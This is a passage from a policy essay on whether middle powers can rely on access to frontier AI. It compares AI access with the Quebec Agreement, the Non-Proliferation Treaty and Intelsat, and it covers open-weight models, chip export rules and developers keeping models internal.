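Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. This is the cheapest transfer on offer and the hardest to revoke. Once a ministry in Nairobi has copied the files to its own computers, the developer has no practical way to get them back. The model would still work if the developer went bankrupt or changed the licence for later users. The ministry doesn't have to trust a promise about that model, because the developer has already delivered it.

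The best open models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A country that lost access to American models now would therefore lose little in quality, if it had the chips to run the best open models. Chatham House recommends open models as part of a hedging strategy, because a government can adapt several of them to its own language and needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Its example is Japan, which buys American chips and cloud services while funding its own Japanese-language models.

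A downloaded model does not improve unless the recipient improves it, which takes expertise and a lot of compute. Most countries would have to wait for a developer to release a better one, and no developer is obliged to. Chinese companies publish model weights partly to win foreign users from better-known American rivals, and a company that had won those users might prefer to charge them. Alibaba already kept its strongest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed while it published smaller ones. The Chinese government could also forbid publication if it came to see the weights as a strategic asset.

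If AI progressed four times as fast as it does today, a model three months behind the frontier would be as outdated as a model one year behind is now.

Open weights also carry a risk, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be good at designing weapons or breaking into power grids. The recipient countries are among those at risk. A developer that takes this seriously has a good reason to publish less as its models become more capable, so the form of sharing that is hardest to revoke may be the first that developers stop offering.

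### How access has changed since 2025

The first test of American reliability came within months. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, each got an allowance of about 50,000 of the best chips then available through 2027. A country could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and security rules with America's.

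The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. Poland benefited because the withdrawal removed a limit on it. Japan could still buy chips but lost a written preference over most of the world. Any country that had started changing its laws to earn the double allowance would have lost the chance to receive it.

This is a mild form of the type shift problem. The new administration had different ideas about who should get chips, and no foreign government had a right to be consulted. The rules have kept changing since. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has considered public comments. The rule was meant to close what Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls a loophole.

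Companies can also hold back their models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had access. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

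The restriction was brief, and Anthropic had a good reason for it. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But for two months a private American company decided whose software would be protected first. Banks and electricity companies outside the chosen group had no claim to early protection, even if they paid for Anthropic's other models. Britain probably got access because Anthropic valued the work of Britain's testers. Other middle powers could build this kind of leverage fairly cheaply.

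The next restriction could last longer. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

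If developers kept their best models to themselves, most access agreements would offer no protection. A developer could keep a promise to provide "the best model we sell" while selling a two-year-old model and using a far better one for its own research. Recipients would be better protected if their access were defined by what the developer itself uses. For example, a contract could give the recipient access to any model within six months of the developer's staff starting to use it. The developer would reasonably want an exception for dangerous models. Because it could also use safety as an excuse to withhold access, the recipient should ask for someone other than the developer to decide when the exception applies.

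### Whether commercial interest is enough

Suppliers have a commercial reason to maintain access. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called global expansion one of the keys to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. Cutting off one country would also make other customers worry about losing access. If OpenAI abandoned Chile without warning, South Korea might start moving its ministries to a Chinese model the same week. The American government also wants to keep those customers from turning to China.

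The record so far partly supports the suppliers. The withdrawal of the 2025 chip rule and the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 gave more people access, and Qatar's deal allows its national company twice as many chips as the old basic allowance gave the whole country. As long as several companies compete for customers and China offers an alternative, a paying middle power can probably keep buying.

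That is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because Washington can still forbid the sale and a supplier without competitors can raise the price.

Selling access may also stop being in a developer's interest. Suppose a customer in Canada pays $3 for an hour on a chip, and that hour would be worth $2 to the developer's own research, so the developer sells it. If the developer's AI systems then become so good at research that the same hour is worth $10 to the developer, it will keep the hour unless the customer pays more than $10. In the model of promise-keeping, this is a rise in the cost of sharing, *s*, and it could happen just as AI is becoming transformative.

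The rivalry with China may not last either, and without it a customer's threat to switch would be empty.

Middle powers can prepare for some of this while they are still attractive customers. Chatham House advises them to get written guarantees of access that state when the supplier may suspend service. It also suggests that they keep enough technical staff at home to run other systems, and that they set aside money and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance. These precautions work well in a dispute with one company, but they would help much less if every leading developer stopped selling its best models at once.

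### Access in return for obligations

Several proposals would make access closer to an entitlement by making it part of a continuing bargain. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the writing of the windfall clause report, proposed an agreement between the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to prevent non-members from undercutting these two commitments, for example through export controls on chips and the machines that make them. The proposal was modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

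Sam Altman made a related proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises it. A US-led international forum would set safety standards and independently assess what models can do. Countries would join by accepting common rules, and companies on their territory would undergo regular inspections. Those that complied would get access to the most powerful models. Altman cited aviation safety, global financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents.

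This kind of bargain has an advantage over a memorandum like Chile's because it gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side. The leader keeps benefiting from the recipient's restraint and its help in controlling dangerous technology. If the leader cheats, members can stop inspecting, stop enforcing export controls or start buying elsewhere.

How long the leader would have reason to continue the arrangement depends on how close behind the other countries are. Suppose members' compliance is worth $40 billion a year to the leader and their access costs it $10 billion. The leader then benefits from continuing. If it pulls so far ahead that no member could build a dangerous system or help anyone else build one, their compliance might be worth only $5 billion, and the leader would be better off ending the arrangement. Good open-weight models would give the leader more reason to continue,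 because other countries' restraint is worth more when they have access to dangerous systems.

The other weakness is that in a forum led by the United States, the country with the most to share would have the most influence over who had earned a share. Even after years of deciding in good faith, it could rule that no country met the standard when it wanted to keep a model to itself. InternetUA also doubts that the United States would hand any of its powers to an international body, since it has shown that it is ready to restrict exports on its own. A middle power considering such an offer should ask for published criteria, a deadline for each decision, and a vote for members on whether a country has complied.

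## Nuclear promises to Britain and to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have already tried offering a powerful technology to countries that accept rules on its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised help with nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the United States had promised Britain lasting cooperation on atomic energy, but it refused most of it within a year of victory. The treaty's members have fared better than Britain did, but suppliers tightened the terms after many of them had joined.

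### Roosevelt's promises to Churchill

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research, and its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. Churchill took until December to answer, and British officials worried about security on the American side, so the two programmes stayed separate. By 1943 the Americans had a much larger programme and were withholding information, so Britain had to bargain for a place in it.

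Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August 1943. Its promises varied in strength:

- Neither country would use the bomb against others without its partner's consent.
- Scientists working in the same field would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas".
- On large plants, the two countries would exchange only what a joint committee thought would help to finish the bomb quickly.
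- The American president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial advantages after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

The commercial clause of the Quebec Agreement let the United States decide how much it owed Britain, just as today's pledges of "broad benefits" from AI let the companies making them decide how much they owe. This did not worry Churchill, who later told Parliament that a commercial monopoly would never have been in America's interest, according to Hansard (1954), the parliamentary record. By then President Eisenhower had offered civilian nuclear technology to the world, so Churchill was right in the end, but the offer came ten years after the agreement.

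In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a stronger promise that "full collaboration" on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could not end the arrangement without Britain's consent.

### Who knew, and whether the promises were binding

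Because the promises were secret, hardly anyone in either government could defend them. The British War Cabinet knew an agreement existed but not its terms. A letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Churchill sent Canada's prime minister a copy on the day he signed. A Soviet spy reported the details to Moscow about two weeks later. The US Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the agreement only in May 1947.

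After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park memorandum. Someone had apparently misfiled it, not knowing that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for the bomb project. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photograph of their copy, which arrived with a covering note from Churchill (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

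Neither country's legislature ratified the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard, Churchill told Parliament that secrecy had made ratification impossible, but that the pact was still "a solemn, formal, and official agreement". UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), an entry in the British treaty database, lists it as a treaty in force from the day it was signed. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration* shows that the United States later printed it in its own treaty series. But under American law a new act of Congress overrides an earlier agreement made by a president, and no outside body could order the United States to keep this one.

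### The end of cooperation

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain was planning plutonium reactors and wanted American help to build them. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain was entitled to that help because it had given up its own projects during the war.

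Truman refused in April 1946. He argued in his memoirs, in a passage reproduced in Papers Past's *CONTROL OF ATOMIC WEAPONS*, that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to supply plant designs after the war. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a paper by Arneson, a State Department adviser, he also maintained that "full and effective cooperation" meant only basic science. American officials also worried that British reactors would be exposed in a future war and that a new agreement might upset the United Nations talks on international control, for which Washington was preparing the Baruch Plan.

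Truman's refusal was defensible under the Quebec Agreement, which limited the exchange of plant designs to what would speed up the wartime bomb. It is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park memorandum, which covered military and commercial work after the war.

Canada had also signed the 1945 memorandum, and Attlee asked its prime minister, Mackenzie King, to support Britain's interpretation. King declined, according to the U.S. State Department, so Britain lacked the support of the other middle power that held the same promise.

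Congress then put the refusal into law by passing the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts. The act ended almost all exchange of atomic information with other countries and made no exception for Britain. In June 1947 Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The American ambassador replied that the law forbade a full exchange, as he reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947).

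Churchill blamed secrecy for the McMahon Act. He showed Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952 and reported that McMahon replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act". McMahon said publicly that nobody had told his committee what Britain had been promised. Attlee answered that informing Congress had been the Truman administration's job.

Publishing the Quebec Agreement would probably have helped but might not have been enough. Truman knew of the agreement when he turned Attlee down, more than three months before he signed the Act. The exposure of a British physicist as a Soviet spy had also made sharing unpopular, and in a 1949 poll 72% of Americans opposed giving atomic secrets to England. The United States had its bomb and no longer needed Britain's scientists.

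Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. The two countries bought ore together, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and from July 1946 they split new supplies equally. Ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short, so the United States reopened talks in late 1947. The agreement of January 1948 cancelled the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. The United States got most of the ore, and in return Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson conceded that in practice the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. Britain had traded ore it could deliver at once for cooperation that the United States could keep restricting.

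Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, but in 1954 Churchill told Parliament that Britain and the United States still had no agreement to exchange weapon designs. Cooperation resumed only after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Americans by launching the first satellite, Sputnik. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. Britain regained American help after showing that it could build the weapons without it. Few middle powers could show the same independence in frontier AI, because they would need chips that the leader controls.

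### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and about 190 states have joined. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British think tank BASIC, describes the treaty as a bargain that links disarmament with the right to peaceful nuclear energy under inspection.

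| Article | What members agree | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| II and III | Members without nuclear weapons will not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and will accept inspections | Little |
| IV | Everyone has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and will facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information | Who must supply what, at what price, and whether this includes the most sensitive technology |
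| VI | Members will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament | When they must finish |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its "supreme interests" | What counts as extraordinary, which the member decides |

Countries without nuclear weapons took on duties that inspectors can check, but the promises they received in return were much vaguer. The treaty's most exact promise about price is in Article V, which covers the use of nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals. The charge to members would exclude the cost of research and development, but governments later gave up on using nuclear explosions this way.

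Article X also limited the original treaty to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, calls the 1995 conference that made this decision a watershed. Members made the treaty permanent and received further promises, including a test-ban treaty and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Members can still withdraw individually, but they gave up the regular chance to refuse renewal together.

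### Help through the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' nuclear sites, also runs a technical cooperation programme that trains staff and supplies equipment, much of it for cancer treatment, farming and water management.

The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set a target of €98 million in voluntary contributions to the fund for 2025, or about €650,000 for each of roughly 150 recipient countries. The fund can pay for a hospital's equipment, but it can't pay for an electricity grid, since a single large power reactor costs several billion euros.

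Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a suggested share of the target for the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* calls Canada's payment of $3.93 million a "voluntary assessed contribution". Of the 177 member states in 2024, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA. The agency's accounts show that voluntary payments for all its work fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, that year.

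Compulsory dues, which cover inspections and most running costs, have also been unreliable. In June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not yet paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

### How suppliers changed the terms

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan and Canada, then began meeting privately in London. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Its members agreed to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. A country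 can use either technology to make its own fuel or to make material for a bomb. In 1992 the group made most nuclear sales conditional on the buyer accepting inspection of all its nuclear sites.

Countries that only bought nuclear technology had no vote on these rules. Suppliers also acted alone. In January 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to Japan and the European Community until they accepted tighter conditions.

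**Tarapur.** In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for thirty years, and India promised to buy it only from the United States. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its claim to the fuel rested on this contract rather than on Article IV of the treaty.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 changed the terms by requiring customers without recognised nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear sites under inspection. Existing customers got about two years to comply. India refused, arguing that the United States could not rewrite the contract on its own. American officials feared that if they stopped supplying fuel, India would consider itself free to extract plutonium from the used American fuel it already held. President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980. The House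 of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

India kept its reactors running because it held something dangerous and another supplier was available. The contract gained India a few years and a close vote in the Senate.

**Tokai.** In 1977 Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai, built with French help. Most of the fuel it planned to use came from the United States, and an existing agreement required American permission to reprocess it. President Carter wanted to discourage the use of plutonium everywhere. Japan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only the year before, partly to secure its civilian nuclear programme. It objected that West Germany and its neighbours did not need American permission.

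That September the two sides agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. In return, Japan postponed a plant for converting the plutonium into a purer form. They extended the arrangement several times, and in 1988 the United States gave its consent in advance for thirty years. Japan had needed eleven years to turn temporary permission into permission it could plan around, even though it was a close ally with a finished reprocessing plant and a large nuclear industry.

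South Korea, also a treaty member and an American ally, did not get the same consent. The US government did not say it supported a process leading to Korean enrichment and reprocessing until November 2025, when it did so as part of a wider deal that included large Korean investments in the United States.

### Who received nuclear help

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tended to help other democracies. His book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) adds that suppliers sometimes used nuclear help to improve their access to oil.

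Countries with these motives can favour a useful outsider over a treaty member with little to offer. In 2008, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring inspection of all nuclear sites. India had never joined the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998, but the United States wanted it as a partner and had campaigned for the exemption. The IAEA's technical help does not depend on treaty membership, and Pakistan, which also stayed out and built a bomb, has received plenty of it.

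In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow sorted the IAEA's aid projects by their possible use in a weapons programme. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue weapons. Some of those countries may have asked for the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the correlation does not prove that the projects caused the weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) reports a similar pattern for civilian nuclear agreements between governments.

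If civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely, a supplier can have an honest reason for withholding it. A recipient cannot easily tell that reason from a wish to protect a market or keep an ally dependent.

### The 2026 review conference

Treaty members hold a conference about every five years to review how well they are keeping their promises. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks at the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

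The main dispute was over a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on singling out Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the text forward because he saw no consensus. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

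Mark Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, and that future ones should not focus on such issues. Uppsala University (2026) is more pessimistic, finding it almost impossible to argue that members are meaningfully upholding disarmament, non-proliferation or peaceful uses.

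That judgment seems too harsh for peaceful uses. In New York, members still expressed general support for all three aims, and civilian nuclear trade continues. But a country that suspects its supplier of withholding help can get little from a review conference, because any text needs consensus and the supplier can block criticism of itself.

### Was Article IV honoured?

About thirty countries generate nuclear power, and most of them started with foreign help. South Korea bought its first power reactor from an American company and has since built four in the United Arab Emirates. Article IV promised an exchange, which can include ordinary sales, and made the right to nuclear energy subject to the ban on weapons. After India's test, suppliers could hardly have kept trusting every buyer's word. On this reading, suppliers largely kept the promise, and their new rules protected the ban on weapons.

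Critics can respond that the treaty's text does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing. Within about a year of joining in 1976, Japan faced conditions on its uranium and its reprocessing plant that were not in the treaty. A group of supplier countries wrote many of the later rules, then exempted India, which had accepted none of the treaty's duties, so critics can fairly ask what members received for their restraint that India did not.

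Both readings are right, but about different technologies. Suppliers mostly kept the promise to share benefits. They were fairly willing to sell reactors and fuel and to help with medicine, all of which kept the buyer dependent on them or posed little danger. But they narrowed the promise to share strategic power, becoming much less willing to share enrichment and reprocessing, which would have let the buyer do without them and could also have produced material for a bomb.

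AI suppliers could follow the same pattern by selling access to models while restricting weights and advanced chips. Three features of the nuclear bargain that helped recipients may be weaker or missing with AI:

| What helped nuclear recipients | How it worked | The position with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | France replaced the United States at Tarapur, and European enrichment companies such as Urenco and Eurodif ended dependence on American fuel | Several developers compete now, but American companies own most of the world's compute, and one developer could pull far ahead |
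| A rival bloc | The Soviet Union sold reactors and fuel, so the United States risked losing customers | China offers an alternative, including open models, until one side wins |
| Members able to leave | A member with a nuclear industry could withdraw and build a bomb, as North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal in 2003 | A country that left an AI agreement would be free to build frontier models but might lack the chips |

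Soviet competition helped customers less than it might have, because the Soviet Union also joined the suppliers' club. Neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might similarly compete to sell ordinary AI services while agreeing to keep their most dangerous models from everyone else.

The most important difference from an AI agreement is probably that treaty members could leave and build nuclear weapons. A new nuclear-armed state would have been dangerous even to a superpower, so suppliers had a reason to keep members satisfied however rich the suppliers became. In the model of promise-keeping, the loss *L* from a broken promise did not shrink much as the leader grew. An AI agreement would be as strong only if a country that left could still seriously harm the leader.

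## Intelsat and other internationally owned technologies

A country that owns part of a technology may have a stronger claim to it than one that has only been promised help, as Britain was under the Quebec Agreement. The best precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the money and the technology to build the system alone, but it let other countries buy shares in 1964, and in 1973 it accepted new terms that ended its majority.

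### Why the United States shared

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union led the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win. Their suggestions included a Moon landing and a global satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States committed to an international system before consulting any foreign partners. American officials wanted to win over developing countries, and they expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that mainly served rich ones.

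In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to find foreign partners and build the satellite system. In a paper for a February 1964 meeting with European governments, American officials wrote that US bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly of the rockets and the technology. The paper is reproduced in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. European governments mainly wanted to be sure that this monopoly would end, and the officials expected to have to promise better terms later in return for running the system at first.

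The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They could still bargain together. COMSAT wanted to deal with them one at a time, and they replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans gave way and sent a delegation to meet them as a group.

### The 1964 bargain

Each member owned a fraction of the whole system and had votes in proportion to what it paid. The initial cost estimate was $200 million, less than 1% of what the Moon landings cost. The table uses the shares listed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Countries that joined later could take up to 17% in total, which would reduce each founder's share proportionally.

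| Founder | Share of costs and votes in 1964 | Part of the $200 million | Share if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million | 50.6% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million | 7.0% |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million | 5.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million | 5.1% |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million | 3.1% |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4 million | 1.7% |

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100% only if the initial American share is 61.0%.

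The United States could win an ordinary vote by itself. On 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets and the prices charged to users, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. The United States had 61 votes, so these proposals needed 73.5. It therefore needed support from some of the other members, who had only 39 votes between them and could pass nothing without it.

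Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so at first the United States needed at least one European vote as well. But for some decisions needed to get the first global system working, 8.5 extra votes were enough if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then proceed with the support of those three countries alone, so the Europeans could not block the project indefinitely.

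In return for their money, members received several things:

- They could use the satellites, at prices meant to cover the system's costs, and own the ground stations in their own countries.
- They got back their capital with a return, in proportion to their shares, from what users paid.
- They could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment.
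- Their manufacturers got a fair share of the contracts, provided their bids matched the best on quality, price and speed.

The last of these was worth less than it sounds because American companies usually made the best bids. In its early years, Intelsat spent about 92% of its money in the United States, which had supplied a little over half of its capital.

The free inventions did not include rockets, and the United States was wary of helping anyone build a separate system. President Johnson approved a policy on American help with foreign communications satellites in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), and under it officials restricted exports of satellites, rockets and detailed designs. When France and West Germany later needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially.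 That experience helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. As with nuclear energy, the United States shared the benefits but withheld the technology that would have made its partners independent.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The 1964 agreement was temporary. The committee that ran Intelsat had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to convene a conference. The new arrangements had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to help set general policy.

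This promise was weaker than it looks, because it did not require the United States to accept a smaller share and the temporary terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The United States could have attended the conference, rejected every proposal and kept its majority.

The talks took 27 months. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation for the second half, recalled that the breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a compromise. The new treaty came into force on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

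| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, and never below about 50.6% | In proportion to use of the satellites, but at most 40% |
| Important decisions | At least 12.5 votes more than the American vote | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
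| Separate international satellites | Members aimed for a single global system | Allowed after consultation |

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) reduced the United States' power to block proposals. Under the 1964 rules, the United States could block a proposal alone. Under the 1971 agreement, with 40% of the votes, it could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but on a board of 20, any 17 members could pass a proposal however few shares they held. The United States therefore needed three other members on its side to be sure of blocking a proposal.

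### Why the promise held

Washburn thought COMSAT's managers gave up their veto because they saw that change was inevitable. Intelsat's membership grew from 69 to 79 countries during the talks, and other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than America's. This resembles Ikenberry's argument that a leader will accept limits if it expects its lead to shrink. But COMSAT was not unanimous, and its chairman seemed to Washburn to take the outcome as a personal defeat. Washburn was describing his own work 14 years after the talks, and may have remembered the American side as more far-sighted than it was.

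Rivalry with the Soviet Union is another explanation. It was clearly a large part of why the United States started Intelsat, and American officials still worried about Intersputnik, the rival organisation the Soviet bloc founded in 1971. An American walkout would have helped Intersputnik. But Intersputnik remained small, and rivalry alone did not make the United States protect Intelsat. President Reagan opened the market to Intelsat's competitors in 1984, when relations with Moscow were very bad.

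The need for foreign ground stations probably mattered more. For telephone calls, a satellite over the Atlantic was of little use to an American company unless somebody in Europe had a station that could receive its signals. The United States also needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies, at conferences where each country had one vote. Better American satellites did not reduce either need. In the model of promise-keeping, the loss *L* from offending the other members stayed high even though they could not build satellites of their own.

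The low military stakes also helped. In 1964 the Pentagon considered sharing the commercial satellites and reserving up to half of their capacity for American government use. European governments privately called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. The American armed forces built separate satellites instead, and the 1971 treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security. The United States could therefore give up control of Intelsat without losing control of anything its armed forces depended on.

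One case cannot show how much each reason contributed. But the ground stations and the low military stakes fit the whole period better than the Cold War does, and neither would necessarily apply to AI.

### How Intelsat ended

By the 1980s private companies could afford to launch satellites. In November 1984 Reagan declared that competing international systems were "required in the national interest". Intelsat answered two months later with a resolution urging its members not to take part in separate systems between the United States and Europe. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) reports that all 109 members except the United States supported it. American regulators approved the first competitor anyway, and it launched a satellite in 1988.

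The other members had no way to stop this. Delegates to the talks of 1969–71 had argued at length over whether to punish a country that ignored Intelsat's findings about a rival system, and had settled on recommendations without penalties. The Europeans had pressed for the freedom to launch regional satellites, while the United States had wanted a single system. The United States did show some restraint at first, barring the new companies from connecting to the public telephone network because the State and Commerce Departments thought Intelsat mattered to foreign relations and defence. Washburn thought this protection had many loopholes.

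Undersea cables hurt Intelsat at least as much. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and by 1996 fibre-optic cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites did between the United States and countries other than Canada and Mexico. By 1999 there were more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit, and fewer than 20 belonged to Intelsat.

Competition also made Intelsat less attractive to rich members. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same type of service, so when competitors forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them for poor countries too. Forethought adds that the end of the Cold War left the United States with less reason to court those countries.

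Congress then used access to the American market to force Intelsat to privatise. A bill described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) would have barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and would have made the United States withdraw from Intelsat if it had not done so properly by 2002. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000. But Hecker (2005), testifying for Congress's auditors in *Telecommunications*, points out that some of Intelsat's owners also wanted to privatise it, because decisions requiring so many governments to agree took too long.

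Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001. Its owners received shares in proportion to what they had invested, and private investors bought the whole company for $5 billion in 2005. The shares let members turn their stakes into money even though they had lost the argument over competition, whereas a country with a 2% stake and no shares to sell would have received nothing.

Poor countries had more to fear, because some of them had no other link to the world's telephone network. The company signed contracts to keep serving them at no more than the old prices, and a small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to supervise it. Katkin judged in 2005 that these protections were strong enough and would survive even a bankruptcy. They now look less secure, because ITSO has to ask the company it supervises for money. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general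 complained that ITSO had received less money than its members had approved, and hoped to persuade SES, the satellite company that was buying Intelsat, to agree to pay enough.

### The Baruch Plan

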